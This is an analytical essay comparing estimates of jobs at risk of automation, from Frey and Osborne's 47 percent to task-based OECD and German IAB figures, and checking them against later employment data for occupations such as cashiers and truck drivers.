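*Training, Automation, and Wages* (Falck, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used PIAAC data on more than 90,000 workers in 37 countries to calculate each worker's automation risk as a share of their tasks, with weights derived from Frey and Osborne's scores. The average risk was 46 percent. Within a detailed occupation, the standard deviation was 16.9 percentage points, so if risks follow a bell curve, about two thirds of workers in an occupation with an average risk of 50 percent lie between 33 and 67 percent. Differences between the averages of related occupations were often much smaller than this spread.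 Information technology professionals averaged 40 percent, for instance, and technicians in the same field 44 percent.

Coarse occupational groups can't explain this spread. If workers in a broad group differed only because they had different detailed occupations, the spread should be smaller within detailed occupations. But Falck and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.167 within broad groups and 0.169 within detailed ones, although they had detailed codes for fewer countries.

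This is the best evidence against Frey and Osborne on this point, but some of the spread must be noise. Two drivers with identical jobs may give different answers about how often they "solve complex problems". The study's figures imply that the standard deviation of risk among all workers is about 0.19, only slightly more than within an occupation. If that were accurate, we could learn very little about workers' risk from their occupation, which is hard to believe when occupations range from surgeon to cashier. Risk probably does vary quite a bit within an occupation, but by less than the survey suggests.

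#### Firms that rearrange the work

Even if workers do different things now, Osborne and Frey expect firms to simplify tasks so that machines can do them. Farm labourers in 1900 also did somewhat different work depending on the soil and weather, yet nearly all farms in rich countries eventually adopted the tractor.

This objection is strong because firms can eliminate jobs without fully automating any of them. For example, four bookkeeping clerks might each work 40 hours a week and spend ten of those hours with clients. If software takes over everything else, none of the four jobs is fully automated, but only 40 hours of client work remain each week. The firm can give all of it to one clerk and dismiss the other three. A study that assesses whether each existing job is automatable would count none of these jobs as at risk.

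The firm could also keep all four and have them spend more time with clients, if there is demand for it. Arntz and colleagues cite Alexandra Spitz-Oener (2006), who found that most of the adjustment to computers came from changes in tasks within occupations rather than from workers moving between them. Neither the 47 percent nor the 9 percent estimate indicates which of these a firm would choose, since that depends on costs and customer demand.

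#### Predicting hidden labels

Both task-based studies also rest on the 70 labels, so Osborne and Frey argue that the only reasonable way to choose between the models is to test which one better predicts labels withheld from it. They say their nonlinear model is substantially more accurate on this test than the linear one in the OECD study.

Comparing the two models' accuracy isn't quite fair, because they predict from different data. Frey and Osborne's model uses occupational profiles, in which differences between individual workers tend to average out. The OECD model uses individual workers' answers. If the task objection is correct and people in the same occupation do different tasks, those answers will predict the occupation's label less reliably, so lower accuracy is to be expected.

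A low share of jobs at high risk can result from a lack of information about which jobs machines could do, a point in Osborne and Frey's favor. A model that found no relationship between tasks and labels would score every occupation at about 0.53, the average of the 70 labels, and would put no jobs above the high-risk threshold of 0.7. Weaker models tend to give scores closer to that average, so fewer jobs pass the threshold.

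### Coarse groups and averaged scores

Coelli and Borland, who also criticized Frey and Osborne's labels, doubt the usual explanation that the estimate fell to 9 percent because workers in the same occupation do different tasks. They attribute the fall mainly to the survey data. PIAAC sorts US workers into only 39 occupational groups and covers a limited set of tasks, so the regression misses large differences in automatability between occupations in the same group. This explanation is plausible, but they give it only in a footnote and refer to an unpublished companion paper on Australian jobs for the evidence.

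Suppose a broad group consists of three occupations with equal numbers of workers, and Frey and Osborne's scores for them are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10. Two thirds of the workers are at high risk, meaning their score is above 0.70. If the survey records only the broad group, the best single prediction for every worker is the average, 0.67. No worker is then classed as high risk, although neither their tasks nor the evidence about what machines can do has changed.

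Averaging can also push the total up, as the second row shows:

| Scores of the three occupations | Average | At high risk before averaging | At high risk after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.10 | 0.67 | Two thirds | None |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.25 | 0.72 | Two thirds | All |

In practice, mixing high and low scores mostly lowers the total, because the average score for the whole US workforce is far below 0.7. The more thoroughly a method mixes them, the closer each worker's score gets to that average.

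Workers' answers about their tasks could prevent this if they showed which occupation each worker belonged to. Some probably do, since people who use programming languages at work are easy to tell from people who don't. But the list of tasks in the 9 percent study includes only two kinds of physical activity, working physically for a long time and using one's hands or fingers, and nothing on caring for others. Sewing machine operators and hairdressers both use their hands all day, yet Frey and Osborne's group labelled the operators automatable and the hairdressers not. Coelli and Borland also say that these data distinguish poorly between routine jobs and non-routine manual ones.

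Some arithmetic also shows that differences between workers can't be the whole explanation. Suppose an occupation's average risk is m and a share x of its workers have a risk below 0.7. Nobody's risk can exceed 1, so the average must be less than 0.7x + (1 − x), which gives

$$x<\frac{1-m}{0.3}$$

If the average automation probability for bookkeeping clerks is 0.98, fewer than 7 percent of them can be below the high-risk threshold of 0.7. For retail salespeople, with an average of 0.92, the limit is about 27 percent. Differences among bookkeeping clerks therefore can't take most of them out of the high-risk group unless the occupation's average is well below 0.98.

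A lower average might be correct, because clerks do some tasks that machines can't, or it might be an artefact of grouping clerks with people in less automatable occupations. The 9 percent estimate doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage made a more careful comparison in *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (2017). Holding other things equal, they put 38 percent of US jobs at high risk when they ignored the variety of tasks within occupations and 9 percent when they took it into account. The fall they attribute to tasks therefore starts at 38 percent, not at Frey and Osborne's 47. But in the 2016 version of this comparison, the occupation-based figures kept all of Frey and Osborne's separate scores for each occupational group, while the task-based figures replaced them with one prediction per worker. If the 38 percent comes from the same procedure,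 part of the fall would appear even if everyone in an occupation did identical work.

Broad occupation codes explain the 14 percent less convincingly, because Nedelkoska and Quintini fitted their model with detailed codes. But they still had to rely on the tasks PIAAC covers and on a simpler model than Frey and Osborne's, so it is still difficult to tell occupations apart by their tasks. Osborne and Frey also note that the OECD study reports results only for broad categories, and say that two or three occupations could account for the entire 14 percent.

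Survey data on individual workers doesn't necessarily produce a low estimate. The Austrian study that compared yes/no labels with fractional ones used PIAAC answers in both versions, and still put 45 percent of workers at high risk with the yes/no labels. If the variety of tasks within occupations were enough to lower the estimate to around a tenth, it should have done so there too.

### Three totals from one set of labels

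The fall from 47 to 9 percent is good evidence that Frey and Osborne's total depends heavily on the choice of data and model, since researchers who accepted their judgements about machines could still reduce it by four fifths. Some of the reduction is probably a real correction, because workers in the same occupation differ and many jobs that scored above 0.9 include tasks that are hard to automate. It is unknown how much of the reduction is real and how much comes from averaging, and there is no reason to think the true figure is halfway between the two estimates.

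Both studies reused the labels that Frey and Osborne's group assigned at a workshop in early 2013, and neither collected new judgments about what machines could do. Even the OECD study, published in 2018, relies on the workshop for its information about technology. The lower estimates are therefore not evidence that machines were less capable than the group believed. If the group was wrong to call accountants fully automatable, that error affects the 9 and 14 percent estimates as well as the 47 percent.

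A separate estimate needs new judgements about what machines can do. A later OECD study, Lassebie and Quintini's *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*, collected some by asking AI researchers how far technology could replicate about 100 skills and abilities. Rating skills one at a time avoids the basic flaw of the 70 labels, which classified whole occupations as automatable or not. Researchers must still decide how many of a job's skills a machine must have before an employer can do without the worker.

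## Estimates for European countries

Frey and Osborne scored American occupations by their risk of automation, and within two years economists had applied the same scores across Europe. These economists estimated that the share of jobs at risk ranged from about a third in Finland to more than 60 percent in Romania. Later task-based estimates for most European countries were between 6 and 15 percent. Estimates for Germany alone range from 12 to 59 percent, which shows how much the choice of method matters.

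### Applying American scores to European workers

Jeremy Bowles of Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, applied the scores for US occupations to the matching occupations in European statistics and added up the workers. His paper, *The computerisation of European jobs*, used 2012 employment data for the 28 countries then in the EU. The exposed share of jobs ranged from the mid-40s to well over 60 percent across countries and averaged 54 percent, according to Bruegel's *Chart of the Week* (2014). Estimated exposure was lower in the wealthy north than in the south and east. The Local's *Robots could take half of jobs in Germany* (2014) gives Bowles's figures as 62 percent for Romania, 56 percent for Italy, Poland, Bulgaria and Greece, and 51 percent for Germany.

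Single-country studies differed more. Mika Pajarinen and Petri Rouvinen of the Finnish research institute ETLA estimated in 2014 that 35.7 percent of Finnish jobs were at high risk. ETLA's *Computerization Threatens One-Third of Finnish and Norwegian Employment* gives about the same share for Norway. The consultancy Deloitte, working with Frey and Osborne, estimated 35 percent for the United Kingdom in 2014. Carsten Brzeski and Inga Burk, who worked for the bank ING-DiBa, calculated 59 percent for Germany in *Die Roboter kommen* ("The robots are coming"), which the bank published in 2015.

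All of these figures assume that an occupation involves the same work everywhere, so that a Finnish shop assistant is as automatable as an American one. Bonin, Gregory and Zierahn (2015), in *Übertragung der Studie von Frey/Osborne (2013) auf Deutschland*, a report for the German labour ministry, checked this assumption against workers' answers in PIAAC. Average differences between Germany and the United States were fairly small, but more Americans than Germans spent a lot of their time teaching others, giving presentations and planning other people's work, all of which are associated with lower automatability scores.

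The figures also depend on US and European job codes corresponding, which they often don't. The US classification has 840 detailed occupations and the international one has 436, so several American occupations may share one international code. Pajarinen and Rouvinen gave Finnish freight handlers the average of four US scores, ranging from 7 percent for supervisors of aircraft cargo to 85 percent for people who move freight by hand. They gave Finnish health care assistants the score for American psychiatric aides, because Frey and Osborne had not scored nursing assistants.

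To measure the effect of converting occupation codes, Pajarinen and Rouvinen applied the international codes to the US workforce as well. The conversion alone cut the US share at high risk from 49.2 to 45.4 percent. Before it, the United States and Finland differed by 13.5 percentage points, so the conversion accounted for nearly four of those points and a different mix of occupations for about ten.

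### Germany from 59 to 12 percent

Brzeski and Burk calculated their 59 percent differently from Frey and Osborne's 47 percent. They multiplied the number of workers in each occupation by its score and added up the results, whereas Frey and Osborne counted every worker in occupations scoring above 70 percent. For example, Germany had about 630,000 insurance clerks, whose occupation scored 66 percent. Brzeski and Burk counted 420,000 of them as at risk, while Frey and Osborne's method would have counted none. Of the 1.57 million cleaners, whose occupation scored 71 percent, Brzeski and Burk counted 1.12 million, while Frey and Osborne's method would have counted them all.

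The 59 percent estimate also excludes 7 million of Germany's 38 million employees, whose occupations Brzeski and Burk could not match to a score. The share for all 38 million employees would range from 48 percent if none of those jobs were automatable to 67 percent if all were.

Bonin and colleagues used the same American scores but kept the 0.7 threshold, and got 42 percent. Where a German occupation matched several US ones, they divided its workers equally among those US occupations, while Brzeski and Burk averaged the scores, which makes extreme scores rarer. When Bonin and colleagues tried both approaches on US data, dividing the workers reproduced the original distribution better.

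Differences in the counting rule, coverage and conversion of occupational codes account for 17 percentage points of the spread in the German estimates, before any analysis of individual tasks. The published figures don't show how much each factor contributes. Bowles's estimate of 51 percent lies between the other two, but Bonin and colleagues thought his conversion of codes was too coarse for the estimate to be very informative about Germany.

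Replacing the occupation scores with a task-based model lowers the estimate for German workers by another 30 points, to 12 percent. Bonin and colleagues calculated this figure with a model they built, the forerunner of the one used for the 9 percent estimate for the United States.

Bonin and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the model. It can assign scores well only if people in high-scoring and low-scoring occupations do clearly different tasks, and in the survey they often didn't. Bonin and colleagues treat this overlap as a central finding, because it shows that people in high-scoring occupations also negotiate, advise and exchange information. But the same result would appear if the survey asked too few relevant questions. Some of the drop is therefore probably an artefact, as with the American estimates, though nobody has established how much.

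Comparing the German estimates of 59 and 12 percent is misleading because the first is an average score and the second is a share above a threshold. The task-based model gives an average of 38 percent for the United States, and the German average is unlikely to be far below that. Comparing averages would put the two approaches perhaps 20 points apart.

### Counting German tasks directly

Katharina Dengler and Britta Matthes of the Institute for Employment Research (IAB), which belongs to Germany's Federal Employment Agency, did without the American scores altogether. They used BERUFENET, the agency's database of occupations, in which experts list the core tasks of each occupation from training regulations and job advertisements. Kropp and Dengler (2019), in *The Impact of Digital Transformation on Regional Labour Markets in Germany*, describe the procedure. Three coders independently researched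 each of about 8,000 tasks to find out whether a computer or a computer-controlled machine could already do it automatically. The "substitution potential" of an occupation is then

$$\frac{\text{core tasks a machine could do}}{\text{all core tasks}}$$

and Dengler and Matthes call it high if it exceeds 70 percent. By this measure, 15 percent of German employees were in highly substitutable occupations in 2013. In Dengler and Matthes (2018), in *The impacts of digital transformation on the labour market*, they conclude that earlier studies had clearly overestimated the risk by not looking at single activities.

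This is the best evidence that the low German figures are not just a by-product of the PIAAC survey. It uses German tasks and new judgements about what machines can do, and it gives everyone in an occupation the same value, so the low total doesn't depend on differences between colleagues. However, the method counts every core task equally because the database doesn't record how long each task takes (IAB 2024). For a bookkeeper, filing would count as much as preparing accounts, even if the filing took an hour and the accounts took a week.

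The agreement between 15 and 12 percent is also partly luck. Dengler and Matthes counted what machines could do in 2013, whereas Frey and Osborne wrote of perhaps a decade or two. IAB researchers have repeated the exercise every three years, and IAB's *Betroffenheit der sozialversicherungspflichtig Beschäftigten vom Substituierbarkeitspotenzial der Berufe* (2021) gives the results:

| Year | Employees in highly substitutable occupations | Share |
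|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 4.4 million | 15 percent |
| 2016 | 8.0 million | 25 percent |
| 2019 | 11.3 million | 34 percent |

Some of the rise reflects technologies that came on the market, such as robots that work alongside people and software that checks insurance applications. The threshold exaggerates the rise, because everyone in an occupation becomes highly substitutable at once when the number of its ten core tasks that machines can do goes from seven to eight. Even so, a measure that more than doubled in six years can't be read as a lasting correction of the higher estimates. Total employment in the groups covered grew from 29.4 to 33.5 million over the same period.

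Manufacturing raises the German figure, and social and health services lower it. In 2016 the share ranged from 14 percent in Vorpommern-Rügen, on the Baltic coast, to 51 percent in the Bavarian district of Dingolfing-Landau.

### Why countries differ

For every country except Germany, Austria and Estonia, the figure in the table's third column is the US share of 9 percent plus the difference that Arntz and colleagues report for that country.

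| Country | US scores applied by occupation | Arntz and colleagues, task-based | Other task-based estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 42, 51 and 59 percent | 12 percent | 15 percent (Dengler and Matthes) |
| Austria | – | 12 percent | – |
| Slovakia | – | about 11 percent | 33 percent (Nedelkoska and Quintini) |
| United Kingdom | 35 percent | about 10 percent | – |
| Norway | about 33 percent | about 10 percent | 6 percent (Nedelkoska and Quintini) |
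| Finland | 36 percent | about 7 percent | – |
| Poland | 56 percent | about 7 percent | – |
| Estonia | – | 6 percent | – |

The estimates differ as much in how they rank countries as in the share of jobs they put at high risk. Bowles estimated a higher share for Poland than for Germany, while Arntz and colleagues estimated a much lower one. The two OECD studies both used PIAAC data, but one put about one in nine Slovak jobs at high risk and the other put one in three.

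Suta (2018) relates a country's exposure to its mix of industries and to the proportion of jobs at high risk within each industry. Arntz and colleagues separated these two influences. To see how much of the gap between Germany and the United States is due to industry mix, they reweighted German workers so that each industry had the same share of employment as in the United States. If h is the actual share at high risk and h̃ is the German share after reweighting, then

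$$h_{DE}-h_{US}=(h_{DE}-\tilde h_{DE})+(\tilde h_{DE}-h_{US})$$

The first bracket is the part due to industry mix, and the second is the remaining part, due to people in the same industry doing different tasks. Arntz and colleagues repeated the calculation for occupations and for levels of education. The three calculations are separate, so the columns below don't add up to the total.

| Country | Gap with the United States, in points | Due to industry mix | Due to occupation mix | Due to education mix |
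|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | +3.2 | −0.4 | +1.2 | +3.1 |
| Austria | +3.2 | +0.6 | −0.1 | +5.5 |
| United Kingdom | +1.3 | −0.8 | +1.2 | +2.6 |
| Norway | +1.0 | −0.6 | −0.4 | +4.4 |
| Poland | −1.7 | +1.6 | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| Estonia | −2.6 | +0.4 | −1.2 | +0.3 |

Industry and occupation mix explain little of the gap with the United States for most countries, although occupation mix explains nearly all of Britain's. This is a problem for estimates that apply American scores to European countries, because only the occupation mix differs between countries in those estimates. Poland's occupation mix, for example, should put its jobs at higher risk than American jobs, as Bowles found, but Poles report tasks that are harder to automate than those of Americans in the same occupations, and this outweighs the effect of the mix.

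Education matters more. Austria has fewer highly educated workers than the United States, which adds 5.5 points to its share. But Austrians do work that is less automatable than that of Americans with the same level of education, which subtracts 2.2 points. The model uses education directly to predict each worker's risk, so a less educated country tends to look riskier even if its people do the same tasks.

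Arntz and colleagues suggest two reasons why people in the same occupation do different work in different countries:

- **Workplace organisation.** Jobs in the United States and Britain involve more communication than jobs in Italy and Germany, and countries where people communicate more at work tend to have fewer jobs at high risk. Communication is also among the tasks in the model, so this is partly built in.
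- **Past investment.** Countries that have spent more on information technology have lower shares at high risk, perhaps because machines already do the automatable tasks there. A high share would then be a backlog of automation that other countries have already been through.

The second explanation makes the estimates harder to use as a warning. A country could lower its share of jobs at high risk by automating those jobs, and the lower share would not show whether the people who had held them found other work.

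### Official estimates before and after generative AI

Official bodies have mostly arrived at low figures too. In 2018 Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, estimated from a survey of about 49,000 workers in all 28 member states that about 14 percent of workers were at very high risk of automation. The UK's Office for National Statistics estimated in 2019 that 7.4 percent of jobs in England were at high risk in 2017, down from 8.1 percent in 2011. It suggested that employers might already have automated some of the riskiest jobs, for instance with supermarket self-checkouts. Both estimates build on Frey and Osborne's approach, so they do not independently confirm the other task-based figures.

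The English share fell while the German share more than doubled, but both results can be right because the methods differed. The German coders reassessed the technology every three years. The English figures mainly reflect shifts in employment between occupations, without a new assessment of what machines could do.

The OECD revised its measure in 2022, replacing the Oxford labels with skill ratings that Lassebie and Quintini had collected from AI researchers. On the new measure, about 27 percent of employment in OECD countries was in the highest-risk occupations, compared with 14 percent in the 2018 study. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the new measure counts an occupation if more than about a quarter of its skills and abilities are easy to automate, a much lower threshold than a 70 percent probability that the whole job is automatable.

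All of these estimates predate generative AI except the German task count, which IAB researchers updated for the technology of 2022. IAB (2024) puts 38 percent of employees in highly substitutable occupations, up from 34 percent in 2019. The automatable share of tasks rose most in occupations that usually require a long university degree, by almost ten percentage points to 36 percent, partly because software could now write code. It did not change in about half of all occupations. IAB (2026) puts the share of employees in highly substitutable occupations at about 36 percent in 2024.

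## What happened to the jobs rated at high risk

Frey and Osborne's 47 percent measured only what machines could do, so counting the jobs that have disappeared is not a fair test of it. The number of employees in the US rose from 132.6 million in May 2013 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Occupational Employment and Wages*, 2014) to 155.5 million in May 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Occupational Employment and Wages*, 2026). This increase refutes the headlines about half of all jobs vanishing, but it helps little in judging the risk scores, because employment usually grows with the population.

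Coelli and Borland propose the fairer test of whether occupations with high scores did worse than those with low scores. Employment also depends on trade, ageing and what people want to buy, so nobody should expect the scores to explain most of what happened. But if technology matters much for jobs and the scores rank occupations correctly, occupations with higher scores should have grown more slowly. They also ask whether the scores predict anything that economists could not already predict from the older distinction between routine and non-routine work.

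### Slower growth across 21 countries

Georgieff and Milanez (2021), in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, compared riskier and safer occupations in 21 OECD countries. They ranked 38 broad occupations using the OECD's own task-based estimates, which had put 14 percent of jobs at high risk, rather than Frey and Osborne's scores. Between 2012 and 2019, employment grew by an average of 6 percent in the riskier half of occupations and 18 percent in the safer half. Total employment rose in every country, from 3.3 percent in Finland to 23.5 percent in Ireland.

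Some of this growth was recovery from the financial crisis. But the OECD's policy brief of the same title (2021) reports that countries with more jobs at risk did not have slower employment growth, and that differences in the depth of the crisis don't explain the result. Those countries also tended to have faster productivity growth. That fits the argument that automation lowers prices and so creates demand for labour, though a pattern across some twenty countries is only suggestive.

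The 12-point gap in average job growth between riskier and safer occupations is weaker evidence for the risk ratings than it looks. The averages give every occupation the same weight, so information technology professionals, whose numbers rose by 51 percent, count as much as the far larger group of sales workers. The safer half also consists largely of managers, professionals and technicians, whose share of employment had been growing for decades, so any ranking that rated graduates' jobs as safe would probably have shown faster growth in the safer half.

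Some occupations were exceptions. The OECD had rated half of food preparation assistants' jobs as high risk, the largest share of any occupation, yet their employment grew faster than that of every other occupation except information technology professionals. Employment fell most, by 13.5 percent, in a catch-all group of clerical workers.

Less educated workers appeared most at risk, since 74 percent of them worked in the riskier half of occupations in 2012, compared with 13 percent of highly educated workers. Their employment rate did not fall relative to that of other groups, largely because their share of the working-age population dropped by four percentage points in seven years. Demand for less educated workers and their supply shrank roughly together, which is good news but doesn't show that displaced workers retrained. If demand had fallen faster than people with little schooling were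 retiring, the group's relative employment rate could have dropped. The less educated workers who remained became more concentrated in the riskiest occupations.

Jobs in higher-risk occupations also became slightly less stable. Over the seven years, workers' average time with their employer, adjusted for age, fell by about one month more for every ten additional points of risk. The effect was larger for older workers.

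### US occupations from 2013 to 2018

Coelli and Borland tested Frey and Osborne's scores against employment in 701 US occupations. Employment in the high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4 percent between 2013 and 2018, compared with 10.9 percent in the others. The gap could easily be due to chance. If the high-risk occupations had been shrinking steadily towards zero over twenty years, they would have lost a quarter of their jobs by 2018.

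The full scores do better than the simple division at 0.7. Coelli and Borland estimated how much more slowly an occupation with a score of 1 grew than an occupation with a score of 0, and then repeated the estimate while holding constant how routine the work was:

| What the regression holds constant | Difference in growth, score of 1 against score of 0 | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
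|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −6.6 points | 0.6 percent |
| Whether the work is routine, and whether it is manual or cognitive | −2.7 points | 35 percent |
| An index of how intensively the work uses routine tasks | −1.6 points | 70 percent |

Frey and Osborne's risk scores predict slower employment growth when used alone. But when Coelli and Borland included measures that economists already had in 2013 in the regression, the scores added no statistically significant predictive power. The result was much the same when they extended the period back to 2010.

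The reason is that the scores overlap heavily with the older categories. About 81 percent of employment in routine office and sales work was in occupations that Frey and Osborne rated at high risk, compared with 12 percent in managerial, professional and technical work. Office and sales employment grew by about 1 percent over the five years, while the other groups grew by 11 or 12 percent. Frey and Osborne's new claim was that much factory, transport and service work was also at high risk, but employment in such work grew about as fast as in professional work.

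Saying the scores add nothing is a little too strong, however. The estimate of −2.7 points has a standard error of 2.85, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −8 to +3. Five years of data rule out only a large effect, and the scores may still contain some useful extra information.

Frey and Osborne's most conspicuous miss was personal care aides. Their model put the occupation at high risk, but the number of aides rose from 1.14 million in 2013 to over 2 million in 2018, and this increase was roughly a fifth of all the jobs added in high-risk occupations. The government now counts them together with home health aides, and the combined occupation had 4.3 million workers in May 2025, more than any other, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for the largest occupations, May 2025*. An ageing population would have increased demand for carers even if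 machines had taken over part of the work. But the score was probably wrong from the start, because helping a frail person wash and dress at home requires considerable social intelligence and dexterity in a cluttered place, both of which Frey and Osborne had named as bottlenecks to automation.

Frey and Osborne's theory of bottlenecks may have predicted job growth better than their scores did. Coelli and Borland found that occupations in the lowest third for physical difficulty grew 6.3 points less than those in the middle third. The theory implies slower growth in less physically difficult jobs, whereas the scores tended to rate physically demanding jobs as riskier. The support is limited because occupations in the highest third also grew somewhat less than those in the middle, though that difference may be due to chance.

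### Occupations that writers held up as examples

In a 2022 review for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Michael Handel examined occupations that four widely cited works on automation had given as examples of jobs under threat. Combined employment in the 27 he could track in the employment statistics grew by 7.5 percent from 2008 to 2018, while total employment grew by 6.6 percent.

Handel separated the occupations that only recent AI and robotics seemed to threaten, such as translators and fast-food workers, from those that older computing had also affected, such as travel ticket agents and journalists. Employment rose by 13.9 percent in the first group and by 2.7 percent in the second. So the occupations that struggled were mostly ones that ordinary software and the internet had been changing for years.

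Setting some of Handel's figures beside Frey and Osborne's scores shows how loose the relationship was:

| Occupation | Score | Change in employment, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | −51 percent |
| Cashiers | 0.97 | +3 percent |
| Paralegals | 0.94 | +14 percent |
| Retail salespeople | 0.92 | +0.5 percent |
| Heavy truck drivers | 0.79 | +9 percent |
| Janitors | 0.66 | +1 percent |
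| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | +32 percent |
| Computer programmers | 0.48 | −41 percent |
| Lawyers | 0.035 | +9 percent |

Job losses that seem to confirm the predictions may have had causes other than automation. Telemarketing lost half its jobs, but the bureau's researchers attribute this mostly to "do not call" registries and caller ID, which helped people avoid the calls but did not automate them. They attribute the decline in programming jobs mostly to firms moving the work abroad.

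In some cases the jobs remained even though a machine existed to do the work. In 2012 a San Francisco start-up demonstrated a machine that could reportedly make 350 hamburgers an hour and pay for itself in less than a year, but fast-food employment grew by nearly 30 percent between 2008 and 2018. Robot vacuum cleaners went on sale in 2002, but the number of maids and housekeepers fell by only 0.3 percent over the same decade.

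Handel wrongly treats the 47 percent as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear in twenty years, but his comparison still shows how unusual such a decline would be. An occupation would have to shrink by a quarter per decade. Only 15 percent of occupations, which held 9 percent of jobs in 1999, shrank that fast between 1999 and 2018. Occupations that lost more than 5 percent of their jobs lost 8.5 million in total, while the rest gained more than 28 million.

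Handel also takes comfort from the bureau's projections of only gradual change up to 2029. There is less reason for confidence in these, because the bureau's projections for 2018 were close for the 27 occupations as a group but missed the steepest declines. The bureau projected that employment would fall by 11 percent for telemarketers and 3 percent for programmers, but it fell by 51 percent and 41 percent.

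### Cashiers, truck drivers, telemarketers and bookkeeping clerks

The number of cashier jobs rose from 3.55 million in 2008 to 3.60 million in 2019, so a test that ended before the pandemic would have counted cashiers as evidence against Frey and Osborne. By 2025 the number had fallen 14 percent, to 3.11 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Cashiers*. In 2019 the bureau had expected a fall of only 7 percent by 2029.

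Cashier jobs are now expected to fall by another 6 percent by 2035 because of self-checkout and online shopping. Neither relies heavily on AI, and at a self-checkout the customer does part of the cashier's former work. Frey and Osborne may have been right that shops could do without cashiers, but this did not require machines that could do everything a cashier does.

The decline also need not put many cashiers out of work. It comes to about 20,000 jobs a year, while the bureau expects about 521,300 openings a year as cashiers retire or move to other occupations. Shops can shrink their staff by hiring slightly fewer people, which would lower the job-finding rate without many layoffs.

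Heavy truck driving jobs increased from 2.03 million in 2019 to 2.24 million in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers*, although truck driving was the standard example of a job about to disappear. The 2024 figure is already higher than the 2.06 million the bureau had projected for 2029, and it expects further growth of 4 percent by 2034.

The number of telemarketers continued a decline that had begun much earlier, falling from about 486,000 in 1999 to 232,000 in May 2013 and 164,000 in 2018. The occupation had thus lost more than half its jobs before Frey and Osborne gave it a score of 0.99, and extending the existing trend would have predicted the later losses.

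Bookkeeping clerks, who scored 0.98, numbered 1.59 million in May 2013. Routine office and sales work, which includes bookkeeping, grew by about 1 percent over the next five years in Coelli and Borland's data. The wider international category of clerks who record numbers and materials also grew more slowly than average between 2012 and 2019, but it did not shrink. The older theory of routine work predicted this kind of stagnation, and the occupation is so far a long way from disappearing.

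### Job losses that employment figures miss

Employment in an occupation can hold steady while people lose their jobs if employers replace them with workers who have different skills. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2023), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, therefore looked at unemployment directly. They obtained monthly counts of people receiving unemployment benefits, broken down by last occupation, from every US state's unemployment insurance office for 2010 to 2020. They used these counts to calculate how likely workers in each occupation were to be on benefits in a given state and month.

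Frank and colleagues then tested how well each of about a dozen measures of occupations explained the variation in this risk. Frey and Osborne's scores explained 0.1 percent of it. The scores from the 9 percent study by Arntz and colleagues explained the most, 10.7 percent. All the measures combined explained 29.1 percent. Education, skills, state and date together explained 57.9 percent, and adding the measures to these raised the total to 76.2 percent. Frank and colleagues conclude that each score captures a different part of AI's effect and that technology probably has a substantial influence on unemployment.

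That conclusion goes further than the data allow. The study has 140,274 observations, or only about 21 groups of occupations per state and month. With so few groups, a dozen measures can easily fit lasting differences between them. Construction workers, for example, claim benefits more often than teachers in any decade, partly because of the weather. Frank and colleagues tested their model on held-back observations, but the same occupational groups presumably appeared in both parts of the data, so this check would not expose the problem. To support the conclusion, the measures would also have to predict a rise in unemployment as the technology spread, but the main analysis compares levels of unemployment rather than changes.

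The broad groups are a partial excuse for Frey and Osborne as well, since averaging across a group removes much of the detail in their scores. Their scores did better at predicting changes in the skills that occupations required. These changes were larger in occupations that they or Arntz and colleagues rated as riskier, as one would expect if machines took over some tasks and workers moved to others.

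### A failed estimate or a slow start

ITIF's *Oops* (2022) makes the bluntest case that the estimate failed. ITIF advocates faster adoption of new technology, so it has a stake in calming fears about jobs. It describes the 47 percent as the share of jobs that "would likely be eliminated" and points out that the US economy had instead added 16 million jobs since 2013, with unemployment at 3.7 percent. Employment of insurance underwriters, rated among the occupations most at risk, rose by 16.4 percent up to the end of 2021, while employment of recreational therapists, rated the safest, fell by 8.9 percent.

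Two hand-picked occupations prove very little. ITIF's better evidence is a correlation of 0.26 between the risk scores and job losses across all the occupations, which means the scores account for about 7 percent of the variation. This counts slightly in Frey and Osborne's favour, because the correlation is in the direction their ranking implies, although ITIF presents it as a failure.

Another possible explanation is that adoption is slow and the forecast period has not ended. Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" ends between 2023 and 2033. Handel's own figures show how long the effects of a technology can take. Personal computers spread through offices from the early 1980s, but there were still 271,000 jobs for word processors and typists in 1999. By 2018 four fifths of those jobs had gone, though someone checking in 1990 might have concluded that typists were safe.

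Evidence could count against either reading. The claim that the estimate failed would have been hard to maintain if high-scoring occupations had shrunk while the rest grew, and if the gap had remained after allowing for routine work. Nothing like this had happened by 2018, although cashiers have since moved in that direction. The slow-adoption reading is compatible with any result unless it comes with a date or condition for testing it. It would be hard to defend if high-scoring occupations were still growing as fast as others in 2033. It would be hard to defend sooner if employers who had installed the machines kept as many workers as before, because slow adoption could not then explain why the jobs survived.

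Slow adoption is a good explanation for why so few jobs have gone, but a worse one for why the scores have ranked occupations so poorly. Even if adoption is slow, one would expect it to begin where machines can most easily do the work. Costs and regulation also affect where employers start, and the growth in trucking may be an example. In that case, the scores are of little use for predicting which workers will be affected next, even if they are accurate about what machines can do.

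So far the evidence favours the critics on the ranking of jobs by risk, but it doesn't settle what machines could have done. Job counts don't show whether a machine didn't work or nobody bought it. Finding out requires data on which employers or regions installed the equipment and what then happened to their workers. The most thorough such data are on industrial robots.

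## What industrial robots did to employment in the United States and Europe

Robots had been replacing factory workers for decades before Frey and Osborne made their estimate, so economists can compare places that adopted many robots with places that adopted few. American areas with more robots lost jobs in shops and construction as well as in factories. Germany installed far more robots per worker than the United States, but its service sector seems to have added about as many jobs as its manufacturing sector lost.

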